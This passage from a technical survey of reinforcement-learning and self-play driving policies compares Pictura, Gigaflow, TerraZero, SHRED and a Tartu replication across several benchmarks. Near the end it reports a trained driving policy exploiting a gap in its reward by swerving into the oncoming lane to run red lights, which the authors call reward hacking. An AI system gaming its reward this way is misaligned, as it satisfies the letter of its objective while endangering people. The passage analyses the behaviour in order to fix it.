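| | All road points | 96.9% |
| | Road edges only | 97.3% |
| Training data, tested on Waymo scenes | nuPlan | 76.8% |
| | Waymo | 97.3% |
| | Both | 96.2% |
| Training data, tested on nuPlan scenes | Waymo | 87.7% |
| | nuPlan | 95.3% |
| | Both | 95.4% |

The choice of network made by far the largest difference. This is consistent with the argument for ignoring the order of objects, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because attention also lets a network relate objects to each other and the comparison included no network with simple pooling. The road description mattered little, with its four versions within 1.3 points of each other. Those versions also differed in whether they covered 50 or 70 metres ahead.

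Policies performed much worse when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, but training on both mostly closed the gap. The policy trained on nuPlan failed in 23 per cent of Waymo scenes. It collided in 7.3 per cent and left the road in 1.3 per cent, so the other failures, at least 14 per cent of scenes, must be red-light violations. Traffic lights therefore seem to cause much of the difficulty, perhaps because the two datasets record them differently.

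After 36 hours of training on one graphics processor, the best policy drove for eight seconds without a failure in 97.4 per cent of scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Charraut and colleagues call this completing the scenario, although the policy did not have to reach a destination. It covered 169 per cent of the human driver's distance, so it drove hastily, as the Waymax baseline did. The recorded human drives scored only 98.1 per cent because of errors in the data. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored 92.8 per cent. When the researchers counted only collisions that were the planner's fault, its score rose to 97.7, against 98.0 for the learned policy. Most of the learned policy's lead therefore comes from crashes that were not the planner's fault, such as replayed cars hitting the host from behind.

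V-Max also prevents the route given to the policy from revealing where the human driver stopped. If the route is the human's recorded path, and that path ends just before a junction, the policy can learn to stop where the path ends without responding to the traffic light. V-Max therefore rebuilds the routes from the lane map so that they continue past the point where the human stopped.

These experiments compare lists with other lists. Szőke compared a list with an overhead image on a simulated motorway, and by the end of training in traffic both policies were completing about 80 per cent of their drives. The image policy reached that rate within 15,000 attempts, while the list policy trained for 65,000. But the image policy also had memory, different actions, more varied traffic and, in its better version, a different reward. The faster learning may have come from any of these differences.

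### Pictura: self-play on camera views

Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, used self-play to train a policy called Alberti, which gets information about other road users only from the host's cameras. Their simulator draws vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as coloured boxes, traffic lights as discs and lane markings as lines, with no textures or lighting. Each road user receives four images of 96 by 54 pixels (62,208 numbers in total), along with its own speed, size and next waypoints. A small convolutional network compresses the images, and PPO trains it together with the rest of the policy. Drawing the images takes only about a tenth of the training time.

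Alberti trained for 50 billion agent steps, each a tenth of a second for one road user. That is about 158 years of experience and 35 million km, all in eight CARLA towns. Training ran on 32 graphics processors.

Yin and colleagues trained two list-based policies for the same number of steps. One received the inputs used in Gigaflow, a large self-play system. These inputs include exact data on hidden vehicles. The other received a shorter list that omitted other vehicles' speeds and the host's offset and angle in its lane. The table includes only collisions where the host was at fault, and each percentage is the share of drives with at least one such event.

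| Test | Policy | Collision | Left the road | Ran a red light | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA towns | Full list | 4.3% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 15.4 per drive |
| | Reduced list | 3.7% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 12.8 per drive |
| | Cameras | 6.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 11.2 per drive |
| Waymo road layouts | Full list | 1.5% | 6.7% | – | 72% of drives |
| | Reduced list | 2.9% | 14.3% | – | 59% of drives |
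| | Cameras | 0.6% | 1.4% | – | 86% of drives |

In the CARLA towns, the camera policy ran red lights about six times as often as the others. The researchers suggest this is because a traffic light covers only a few pixels, whereas the object list includes its colour directly, even when the light is far away.

The camera policy did best on the Waymo layouts, which none of the policies had trained on. The researchers think this is because roads in the two datasets look alike once the simulator has drawn them, while the raw numbers in a list, such as lane spacing, differ more. This is plausible, but the test was favourable. The Waymo layouts contained no traffic lights, which were Alberti's main weakness, and copies of the tested policy drove the other cars. The images were also simple drawings, so the result is only weak evidence of how Alberti would drive with real cameras.

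The most informative tests concern hidden road users. In one, the researchers deleted nearby road users from a scene, one at a time, and measured how much each deletion changed the probability of braking. For Alberti, the change fell to zero when the road user was fully hidden, because deleting a hidden object does not alter the images. The full-list policy still responded to these deletions, so its braking depended on information that a real car would lack.

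In the other test, each policy took over the same car as it approached a blind corner that hid an oncoming vehicle. Over hundreds of trials, Alberti approached more slowly and was further from the other vehicle when it came into view. From then on, the two policies braked at similar rates. At similar corners that hid nothing, the full-list policy sped up, while Alberti was as cautious as before.

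### Distilling a privileged teacher into a camera policy

The more common way to train a camera policy is distillation, in which a policy with privileged state learns to drive first and a camera policy then learns to imitate it. Rowe and colleagues did this in three stages:

1. A teacher learned from object lists by self-play, using PPO, for 25 billion steps. It is a small network with max pooling, and training took a day on eight graphics processors.
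2. A student learned from simplified camera images for 150 million steps, which took 36 hours on eight processors. In each situation that came up, the simulator copied the scene and let the teacher drive every car in the copy for four seconds. The student then learned to predict the teacher's path. At first the teacher also did much of the driving in the original scene, but by the end the student drove every car.
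3. The researchers adapted the student to real photographs. They paired each photograph with a simplified drawing of the same scene and trained the image-processing part to produce the same internal features from both. The planning part stayed fixed.

The second stage is a form of DAgger (dataset aggregation). The teacher demonstrates what to do in the situations that the student's own driving leads to, so the student learns to recover from its mistakes, unlike in behaviour cloning.

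With the same small network, distillation reached a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning directly from images. The score is the percentage of drives completed minus the percentages in which the car collided or left the road. The comparison leaves out the teacher's 25 billion steps, although each of these takes much less compute because the teacher processes no images.

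On HUGSIM, which reconstructs real scenes, the best student scored 38.5, and the same network trained to imitate human drivers scored 35.7. In a simpler version that outputs a single path, the student scored 33.2 and the imitator 20.7. The simpler student's score fell to 18.5 when the third stage didn't include matching internal features. On the hardest HUGSIM scenes, where other cars behave most aggressively, the best student scored 21.6 and the imitator 32.5. The researchers found that the imitator drove fast enough to get away from these cars, while the student gave way and often got stuck. Over all the scenes, the student's collisions happened at 2.0 m/s on average and the imitator's at 5.3 m/s.

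NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark in which the other cars do not react to the planned path, gave a similar result. The student scored 50.1 and the human imitator 48.3, but an imitator trained on extra simulated data scored 54.7.

Distillation has a basic flaw when the teacher has information that the student lacks. Suppose one parked van in ten hides a pedestrian, and the teacher slows to 2 m/s for those vans but passes the others at 10 m/s. The student receives the same image in both cases, so it has to choose one speed. If training minimises the average absolute error, as it did for the single-path student, the best prediction is the median, 10 m/s. With squared error it is the mean, 9.2 m/s, which isn't safe either. Letting the student drive during training doesn't help, because the teacher's demonstrations still depend on what is behind the van. Reinforcement learning from the student's own images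 would trade off the risk of a crash against the time lost, and with a large enough crash penalty the student would slow down for every van.

Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *Pictura* cites LEAD, a 2026 paper in which limiting the teacher to what the student's sensors could detect improved the student's driving. This approach keeps most of the savings of distillation.

The two teams disagree about whether the teacher is necessary. Rowe and colleagues call reinforcement learning from images prohibitively inefficient for networks as large as theirs. Alberti does not refute this, since its network is small and its images are low-resolution. Yin and colleagues expect a distilled policy to copy the teacher's bold driving at blind corners, but they did not train one to check. Only the distilled policy has driven from realistic images so far.

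### Missing speeds, noisy detections and hidden intentions

Alberti has a different problem with hidden pedestrians because it has no memory. In one test, the researchers moved a pedestrian along a path that ended behind a vehicle. Alberti became more likely to brake while the pedestrian was visible, but this effect disappeared once the vehicle hid the pedestrian. The researchers present this as evidence that the policy relies on what its cameras show, but a careful driver who had just watched someone walk behind a van would still slow down.

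The simplest way to give a policy memory is to include several recent frames in its input. Five frames at ten a second span 0.4 seconds, which is enough to estimate speed but too short to keep track of a pedestrian who disappeared a second ago. A recurrent network can retain information for longer. Szőke used a common type, long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and learns which to keep and which to overwrite. His policy with an LSTM braked and overtook earlier than the one without, but the two also differed in other ways, so this can't be attributed to memory alone.

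The reduced list in *Pictura* omits both speeds and lane measurements. In the CARLA towns, the policy with this list had no more collisions than the full-list policy but reached 17 per cent fewer goals. On the Waymo layouts, it collided about twice as often. Because the list omits both kinds of information, the effect of missing speeds alone remains unclear.

Detection noise makes speeds harder to estimate. If each measured position has a typical error of 0.3 metres, a speed calculated from two frames a tenth of a second apart has a typical error of 4.2 m/s. Using frames 0.4 seconds apart reduces this to 1.1 m/s, but the estimate then responds more slowly when the other car brakes.

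A designer can prepare the policy for perception errors by adding them in simulation, for example by randomly shifting positions or deleting detections, but the simulated errors need to resemble real ones. Suppose the simulator deletes a pedestrian from each frame independently with probability 0.1. The chance that any five consecutive frames all miss the pedestrian is then 1 in 100,000, so in simulation a policy with memory can safely assume that a pedestrian who is still there will reappear almost at once. That assumption can fail on the road, where a detector may miss someone in dark clothes for several seconds.

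V-Max can add noise to the observations and remove hidden objects from the list, but its published robustness test instead shifts the host's path during the first second, before the policy takes over. With this shift, the share of scenarios without a failure fell from 97.4 to 94.5 per cent for the SAC policy and from 84.6 to 35.2 per cent for a behaviour-cloned policy. The test measures how well a policy recovers from a bad position and gives little evidence of how well it handles bad detections.

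Removing hidden objects from a list could also produce Alberti's caution at blind corners, without the computation needed to draw images. The comparison in *Pictura* does not test this, because the reduced list still included hidden vehicles.

None of the three encodings includes other drivers' intentions. In *Pictura*, each car has randomly drawn reward weights, so some drivers care much less about collisions than others, and no car can observe another's weights. Memory helps the policy recognize a reckless driver only after that driver has done something unusual. Until then, the host car needs an action that is safe with any kind of driver.

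## Gigaflow: one policy drives every car in the simulation

Gigaflow is a simulator from Apple in which one neural network controls every road user. Each road user has its own randomly drawn reward weights, which the others cannot observe, so the policy has to learn to drive among careful and reckless versions of itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy this way for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any recorded human driving. The policy outscored the best specialised planners they could find on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax.

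### A world without scripted scenarios

The training maps are eight CARLA towns with 136 km of lanes in total. Stretching, skewing and mirroring the towns produces 128 variants. The simulator places between 1 and 150 road users at random positions in each world and sends each one to a random destination through up to three waypoints. Merges and conflicts at junctions arise without scripting, because many road users need the same stretch of road. After enough training, the cars take turns at merges, resolve gridlocks and turn round to avoid a blocked street.

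The simulator also makes signals and drivers unreliable. One episode in five has no traffic lights, and in the rest many lights are missing or have odd timings. Up to 5 per cent of road users sometimes stop receiving information about other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random. The researchers leave these road users' actions out of the training data, so the policy learns to cope with such driving without learning to reproduce it.

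### Inputs and actions

The policy receives object lists containing the road user's own speed and position in its lane, nearby stop lines and traffic lights, and the 80 nearest points on the road edges, about a metre apart. It also receives lane points at 40-metre intervals, up to 200 metres away, each with the remaining distance to the next goal. For the nearest 20 road users, it receives position, heading, velocity and size, but not goals, accelerations or reward weights. Gigaflow does not model occlusion, so these 20 can include road users that would be hidden from view.

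The network uses max pooling and has no memory. The policy and the critic have 3 million parameters each, which gives the total of 6 million that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report.

During training, the policy picks one of 12 actions every 0.3 seconds. Each action sets how fast the car's forward acceleration changes (−15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³) and how fast its sideways acceleration changes (−4, 0 or 4 m/s³). If the policy picks −15 for a car at steady speed, the car is braking at about 4.5 m/s² one step later. The simulator caps braking at 5 m/s², well below the braking in a real emergency stop.

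### Reward conditioning, step by step

Reward conditioning means giving the policy the weights of its own reward as an input. Gigaflow randomises ten numbers in the reward. These are the main ones:

| Event | Reward | Range of the random weight $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 | None, but the required precision varies from 2 to 12 metres |
| Collision at speed $v$ (m/s) | $-(\alpha + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 3 |
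| Leaving the road | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit | $-\alpha$ at each step | 0 to 0.1 |

Much smaller terms cover lane position, driving direction and reversing. The conditioning works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws a full set of weights for every road user. Suppose car A gets a red-light weight of 0.9 and car B gets 0.01.
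2. The simulator uses each car's own weights to calculate its rewards throughout the episode.
3. Each car's weights also form part of its input. A small network converts them into features, which join the features of the road and the traffic before the policy chooses an action.
4. PPO updates the shared network with the experience of all the road users. The same scene can occur with different weights and so with different rewards, which means that the network can maximise its return only by making its actions depend on the weights.
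5. After training, an engineer chooses a driving style by setting the weights, with no retraining.

For example, suppose cars A and B both reach a red light that lasts ten seconds. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per step, so waiting reduces the value of later rewards by about 3 per cent. If the only later reward is 1 point for reaching the destination, each car loses about 0.03 points by waiting. Car A waits because it would lose 0.9 points by running the light, but car B would lose only 0.01, so it crosses if the junction is clear.

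The same arithmetic explains why no red light in the simulator lasts longer than ten seconds. A car waiting at a two-minute light would lose about 0.33 points, and cars with weights well above car B's would learn to run it. The researchers found that the trained policy also waits at the longer lights in the benchmarks. They attribute this to the policy being reactive, since without memory it can't tell how long it has been waiting.

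The policy can act as a truck or a cyclist in much the same way. The simulator draws a length from 0.8 to 7 metres, a width from 0.8 to 3 metres, and limits on speed and acceleration, and gives these to the policy too. In one test, a slender vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn and a longer one made a three-point turn. But every road user follows the same steered-vehicle model, so a Gigaflow pedestrian is in effect a very small car. The published ranges give even the smallest road users a top speed of at least 13 m/s.

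The researchers tried 200 random settings in nuPlan scenes to find out which weights change the driving most. The preferred position within the lane explained most of the variation in the paths, followed by how precisely the car had to reach its goal. The collision weight was not among the top six. So in ordinary scenes, the cars differ more in where and how smoothly they drive than in how reckless they are.

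Even with the highest collision weight, Gigaflow's reward would do badly in Knox and colleagues' audit. At that weight, a crash at 10 m/s loses 4 points. Completing a trip with three waypoints and a destination earns 4 points, and crashing halfway through it scores 2 − 4 = −2. If staying parked scores 0, driving has the higher expected score until crashes outnumber completed trips by two to one. As with the CARLA reward, this matters mainly when the car cannot complete the trip safely.

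The small penalty avoids the variance problem that Mobileye identified in 2016. Because the simulator contains so many careless drivers, dangerous situations also arise far more often than they would on a real road.

### A trillion steps in ten days

Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. A full training run covers a trillion steps, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million km, which puts the full run at about $8,000.

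Most of this experience is uneventful. When a car follows an empty lane, the critic predicts the return almost perfectly, so the advantage is close to zero and the step barely changes the policy. The researchers therefore discard every step whose advantage is smaller than 1 per cent of the recent maximum. This removes about 80 per cent of the data and raises the training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second. In a shorter experiment, a policy trained without the filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on one CARLA benchmark.

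Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, a crash blocked all but one lane of a motorway and every car had to merge. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided each other, but only those on the right got through. All of them merged reliably only after 100 billion steps.

### Scores on three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier planner in the comparison |
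|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average driving score on three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, IDM traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, IDM traffic: collisions | 0.43% | 4.59% |
| Waymax, IDM traffic: left the road | 0.43% | 1.11% |

The Waymax result looks the most dramatic, but the earlier planner in that comparison is the weakest competitor, a behaviour-cloned baseline that Fu and colleagues deliberately kept simple. On nuPlan, the margin over the best specialist is 1.6 points. On CARLA, the opponent was a rule-based driver with exact information about the traffic, but Gigaflow had trained on variants of CARLA's maps. The best evidence for robust driving is that one network, with no further training, did well under three scoring systems, on real road layouts it had not trained on and among cars it did not control.

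Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also reviewed the collisions and judged that only 5 of the 187 in Waymax were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others involved IDM cars that swerved or drove into the host, or scenes that began with two objects already overlapping. The researchers made these judgements themselves, though they published the videos. The low collision rates are also partly due to the forgiving IDM traffic, which had hidden the faults of the Waymax policies described earlier.

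### What "3 million km between incidents" measures

In a separate test, the policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents, equivalent to 17.5 years of continuous driving. An incident was a collision or a departure from the road, so running a red light did not count. The test ran in a modified version of the training simulator, where the same policy drove every car.

| | Training | Long test |
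|---|---|---|
| Road users per world | 1 to 150 | 50 |
| Reward weights | Random | The same cautious values for every car |
| Length of road users | 0.8 to 7 m | 2 to 5.5 m |
| Traffic lights | Random timings, many missing | CARLA's normal system |
| Decisions per second | 3.3 | 15 |
| Random disturbances to movement | Yes | No |
| Other road users in the input | Nearest 20 | Up to nearest 40 |

All the vehicles were at least 1.5 metres wide, so the roads had no pedestrians or bicycles. Each car treated itself as 10 cm larger on every side, which gave it a safety margin.

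The figure therefore measures how rarely cautious copies of one policy hit each other or leave the road when all of them receive accurate information. Since the copies share any convention the policy has learned, the test cannot show whether human drivers follow it too. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on keeping self-play traffic close to human driving, identifies divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to real-world use.

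For reference, the Gigaflow paper cites a rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km or so for American drivers, and a narrower San Francisco study that found one crash per 24,800 km. Neither figure is a fair comparison. Human drivers face rain, hidden pedestrians and other people's mistakes, while Gigaflow's cars averaged only about 20 km/h. However, the simulator counts every slight contact, unlike police reports.

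The researchers found that at such low crash rates, rare simulator bugs could account for most of the remaining incidents. They repeatedly watched videos of these incidents to find and fix the causes. Some cars had been wrongly recorded as leaving the road when they crossed gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide.

### Self-play from recorded starting positions

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with far less computing power. One policy drove up to 64 vehicles at a time in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each vehicle started at its recorded starting position and had nine seconds to reach its recorded final position. The policy earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.75 points for a collision or for leaving the road. The network had about 50,000 parameters and trained for a day on one graphics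 processor.

In 10,000 scenes that the policy had not trained on, an average of 0.44 per cent of the vehicles in a scene collided and 0.31 per cent left the road, while 99.8 per cent reached their goals. Many of the vehicles had started next to their goals and only had to stay put. When the researchers excluded these vehicles, the rates were 0.5 per cent for collisions and 0.6 per cent for leaving the road. About 9 per cent of the test scenes contained at least one failure. The researchers put the crash rate at roughly one every 30 minutes of driving, far worse than that of human drivers.

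Training on a variety of scenes helped the policy generalise, and with 10,000 or more it did about as well in new scenes as in familiar ones. But it struggled with roundabouts, and when the researchers moved the goals behind the vehicles in 13 scenes, only 54 per cent of the vehicles reached them. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those 13 scenes raised this to 100 per cent, but that doesn't show whether the skill would carry over to other scenes.

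Cornelisse and colleagues claim at least a 15-fold improvement over the best imitation-trained traffic models, which collided in 5 to 6 per cent of scenes. Some of this difference may come from the task, because their policy received the recorded destination as its goal, while the imitation models had to continue the scene without one. The test also left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

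### Does self-play itself bring the gain?

Self-play produced both the smaller study's policy, which crashed every half hour, and Gigaflow's, which had an incident every 17.5 years, so self-play alone does not determine how safe a policy looks. The two studies differ in the amount of training, the random weights and drivers, and the test itself. An experiment that isolates the effect of self-play has to change only what controls the other cars.

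*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the electric-car maker Xiaomi EV, describes such a variation. Its driving policy, DriveRL, normally learns alone. Training starts from recorded nuPlan scenes, half with replayed traffic and half with IDM cars, some of which may brake suddenly. Pedestrians follow the recording. The team ran about 197,000 worlds in parallel on 96 GPUs for 21 hours. If every world completed its 110 steps before each update, the total is about 50 billion steps, a twentieth of Gigaflow's.

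In the self-play version, the policy also drives selected remote vehicles, each with its own observation and goal. The rest remain under IDM or replay. The Xiaomi team describes the benefit on nuPlan as small. The scores of the version that learned alone show how little room there was for improvement:

| Planner | Other cars in training | nuPlan, replayed traffic | nuPlan, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
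| DriveRL | IDM and replayed | 95.16 | 94.25 |
| CaRL | IDM and replayed | 93.87 | 93.12 |
| Gigaflow | Copies of the policy | – | 93.80 |
| PDM-Closed | None (rule-based) | 92.84 | 92.12 |

A policy can therefore beat Gigaflow's nuPlan score without self-play. However, DriveRL trained on nuPlan scenes and with the two kinds of traffic that the benchmark uses, and Gigaflow did neither, so the result does not show that self-play is useless. The Xiaomi team argues that nuPlan cannot measure what self-play adds, because interacting more naturally with IDM cars does not improve a policy's score. This explanation is plausible, since rankings on nuPlan changed when Peng and colleagues replaced its IDM cars with learned ones. If it is correct, nuPlan also provides no evidence for self-play. Xiaomi still uses the self-play version for real-world deployment, reasoning that real drivers respond to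 the host car in ways that scripted and replayed cars do not.

Other evidence suggests that the variety of drivers matters more than having copies of the policy on the road. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained planners by self-play for 100 billion steps and tested them among learned cars and IDM cars. More training did not close the performance gap between the two kinds of traffic, even with a more detailed reward. The paper proposes Gigaflow's reward conditioning as a remedy because it exposes the policy to many driving styles during self-play. Scale also remains a possible explanation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on Gigaflow's ideas to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, but fell short of Gigaflow's benchmark results.

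### TerraZero and SHRED: real maps and separate road-user types

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) at the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition also use self-play, but in a different simulated world. They object that Gigaflow's maps are all variants of a few synthetic towns, that it has no construction zones or jaywalkers, and that everything in it moves like a car. Their simulator combines five CARLA towns with real road layouts from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets, including places where traffic drives on the left. It uses only the maps from these datasets, not the recorded driving.

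TerraZero adds rule-based road users to the learned ones, such as parked cars, groups of crashed vehicles and pedestrians who cross without warning. This guarantees that the policy meets these situations, which depend more on chance in Gigaflow. Pedestrians can turn on the spot, cyclists and cars steer like wheeled vehicles, and the truck model also includes tyre forces. One network controls all the types, but each type can choose only from its own actions. Wu and colleagues report that one policy, trained without human demonstrations, ranked first on both nuPlan and InterPlan, a benchmark of rare and highly interactive scenes.

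They also report 2.8 million steps a second on eight graphics processors, against 530,000 for Gigaflow. But the Gigaflow figure is its speed without its filter. With the filter, Gigaflow reaches 1.2 million, so the advantage is closer to twofold than fivefold.

*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simulator but distinguishes more between types of road user. Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists share the part of the network that processes the scene, but each type has its own memory, action output and critic. The rewards also differ. Pedestrians get no reward for following lanes and a mild penalty for entering the road, so they can wait at the kerb or occasionally jaywalk. Cyclists are encouraged to keep to the edge of the lane. A vehicle's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian.

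The researchers used the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge to test whether the resulting traffic resembles real traffic. The challenge gives a simulator about a second of a recorded scene, has it continue the scene 32 times, and scores how probable the real continuation is, based on those 32 versions. On the 2023 version of the challenge, recorded human driving scores 0.72 and traffic that never moves scores 0.50.

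| Traffic model | Overall realism | Speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 0.619 | 0.261 | 0.808 |
| SHRED, one type for all road users | 0.604 | 0.247 | 0.879 |
| SHRED, separate types | 0.631 | 0.353 | 0.894 |

Chang and colleagues attribute SHRED's lead over Gigaflow to its separate types. The speed results fit this explanation, because the single-type version did no better than Gigaflow. But the single-type version already had most of the gain in time to collision, so most of that gain must have another cause. The overall comparison with Gigaflow is also uneven, because a simple script controlled Gigaflow's pedestrians in this test, while SHRED's had learned to walk by self-play. Comparing the two SHRED versions therefore gives better evidence, and the separate types added 0.027 in that comparison.

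For planning, Chang and colleagues report that training with all three types clearly beat self-play among vehicles alone, especially in scenes with a lot of interaction. When used to simulate traffic, however, self-play policies still resemble real driving less than the best imitation-based policies do. The top imitation-based entry in the 2023 challenge scored 0.66.

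## The Tartu replication: which traffic rules emerged and which did not

Laur Sisask, Ardi Tampuu and Tambet Matiisen of the University of Tartu, in Estonia, tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with public software and a map of Tartu. Their policies, described in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), scored far below Gigaflow. In tests of specific traffic rules, one of the policies avoided collisions at junctions and nearly always turned from the correct lane. But it ignored give-way lines, and it sometimes got past a red light by driving round the stop line through the oncoming lane.

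The researchers chose Tartu because they want to put a self-play policy in a real car there. The University of Tartu already runs a self-driving car. According to its Autonomous Driving Lab's *Demo ride* page, passengers can travel between bus stops all over the city, with a safety driver in the front. The self-play policies have so far driven only in simulation.

### The training set-up

The map has 436 km of lanes, more than three times as many as Gigaflow's maps. It includes roundabouts, residential junctions where traffic from the right goes first, and signalled junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. Each training episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and takes place in a 200 by 200 metre square. The simulator, a modified version of the open-source PufferDrive, places 32 vehicles in the square, from bicycles to buses, and the policy being trained drives them all. The simulator also places up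 to 48 stationary vehicles, and pedestrians who cross the road on fixed paths without reacting to anyone. Half of the episodes have no working traffic lights. In the others, each light changes at random after 0.5 to 10 seconds.

As in Gigaflow, each vehicle gets randomly drawn reward weights and receives them as an input. These are the main terms:

| Event | Reward | Range of the random weight $\alpha$ |
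|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 | None, but the required precision varies from 1 to 3 metres |
| Hitting another vehicle at speed $v$ (m/s) | $-\alpha(1 + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road at speed $v$ | $-\alpha(1 + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating or braking harder than 3 m/s² | $-\alpha$ at each step | 0 to 0.01 |
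| Driving directly against the lane's direction | About $-\alpha$ at each step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |

Smaller terms reward moving along the road and staying near a preferred position in the lane. If a vehicle's collision weight is 0.5 or more, a collision also ends its episode, so it loses any later waypoints.

The Tartu version multiplies both the fixed part of the collision penalty and the part that depends on speed by a random weight, while Gigaflow multiplies only the fixed part. In Gigaflow, even the most reckless car therefore loses 1 point in a crash at 10 m/s, as much as it earns for a waypoint. In the Tartu version, a car with a weight of 0.1 loses 0.2 points in the same crash, less than it earns for a waypoint, and keeps driving afterwards.

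The reward function penalises crossing a stop line only when the light is red. The map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu, so Sisask and colleagues treated the line at either sign as a give-way line. They did not want the car to stop at an empty junction.

The Tartu team trained two networks. The Deep Sets network, with 596,000 parameters, uses max pooling like Gigaflow's but adds an LSTM memory. The Transformer, with 638,000 parameters, uses attention among all the objects and road segments around the car and has no memory. Each network trained for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. The Transformer takes more computation per step, so it gained only 57 years of driving experience in that time, compared with 630 years for the Deep Sets network. Gigaflow gained 9,500 years in its own training.

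### Scores beside Gigaflow's

| Measure | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving score, leaderboard test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA driving score, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA driving score, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| CARLA route completed, average of the three sets | 48% | 77% | 98% |
| Waymax, IDM traffic: collisions | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |
| Waymax, IDM traffic: combined score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

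In CARLA, the Transformer completed much more of each route than the Deep Sets network but scored no better overall, because it ran more red lights and each violation lowers the score. Without any deductions, its average score would be 77, the same as its route completion, instead of 23. Violations account for about three quarters of its gap to Gigaflow, and unfinished routes account for the rest. The two policies took a wrong turning in 45 per cent of the scenarios, often when stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint, and got stuck in 17 per cent.

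Few of the violations were crashes. The Transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians 16 times across all the routes, about as rarely as Gigaflow did.

The combined Waymax score accounts for collisions, departures from the road and distance covered. Both Tartu policies drove further than the recorded human, so they lost points only for failures. The Transformer failed in about 3.7 per cent of runs and the Deep Sets network in 6.4 per cent. The Transformer scored above the behaviour-cloned baseline that Gigaflow had overtaken, and the Deep Sets network scored slightly below that baseline.

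### Two kinds of red-light violation

Red lights were the Transformer's most frequent violation in CARLA. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 cases and found two unrelated causes.

About 84 per cent came from a difference between the training and test rules. The Tartu simulator penalises a car if any part of it touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA records a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. If the light changes just after the rear bumper has cleared the line, when only the bonnet is inside the junction, the car has obeyed the training rule but broken CARLA's.

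In the other 16 per cent, or about 18 cases, the policy exploited a gap in the penalty. The simulated stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so a car can swing into the oncoming lane, pass the line without touching it and run the red light. This is reward hacking, and Knox and colleagues' sanity checks are designed to find such loopholes.

The reward weights penalised the detour less than crossing a red line. For half of the cars in training, the penalty for two seconds on the wrong side of the road was at most 0.05 points, while the penalty for crossing a red line averaged 0.5. In the tests, with the weights at their maximum, the penalties were about 0.5 points for the same detour and 1 for crossing the line. Waiting would have avoided both penalties, but it delays the reward for every later waypoint. More training alone is unlikely to remove the detour, because this reward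 favours it over waiting.

CARLA's score does not distinguish between the two kinds of violation, although they need different fixes and the second kind would be dangerous in any city. Training with CARLA's rule would remove most violations of the first kind and raise the score, but it might not make the car much safer.

Gigaflow ran almost no red lights in CARLA, which is odd because its lights and penalty seem to have worked much like those in the Tartu replication, as Sisask and colleagues remark. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues complained about CARLA's "fuzzy" checks for red lights and stop signs, but blamed them for only 16 per cent of Gigaflow's few infractions. One untested explanation for the difference is that Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA's own maps, where the stop lines may fit CARLA's checks better.

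### Stop signs, right of way and crosswalks

Stop signs show a similar mixture of mismatched rules and real faults. The researchers watched 117 violations in CARLA:

- In 62 per cent, the car had nobody to give way to and drove on. This is what they wanted at a give-way line, but CARLA requires a stop.
- In 24 per cent, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14 per cent, or about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

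The researchers inspected only violations, so these figures don't measure how often the policy fails to give way when it should. To measure that, they built test scenes on the Tartu map and ran the Transformer in them.

| Test | Scenes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn that starts from the wrong lane | 128 | The car changed to the correct lane first in all but one |
| Two cars on course to collide where a side road joins a main road or roundabout | 63 | No collisions. The car on the main road gave way in 59%, the car on the side road in 41% |
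| The same, with the stop lines hidden from the policy | 63 | The outcome changed in one scene |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | 64 | The car stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walking over the crosswalk | 64 | The car stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15% |

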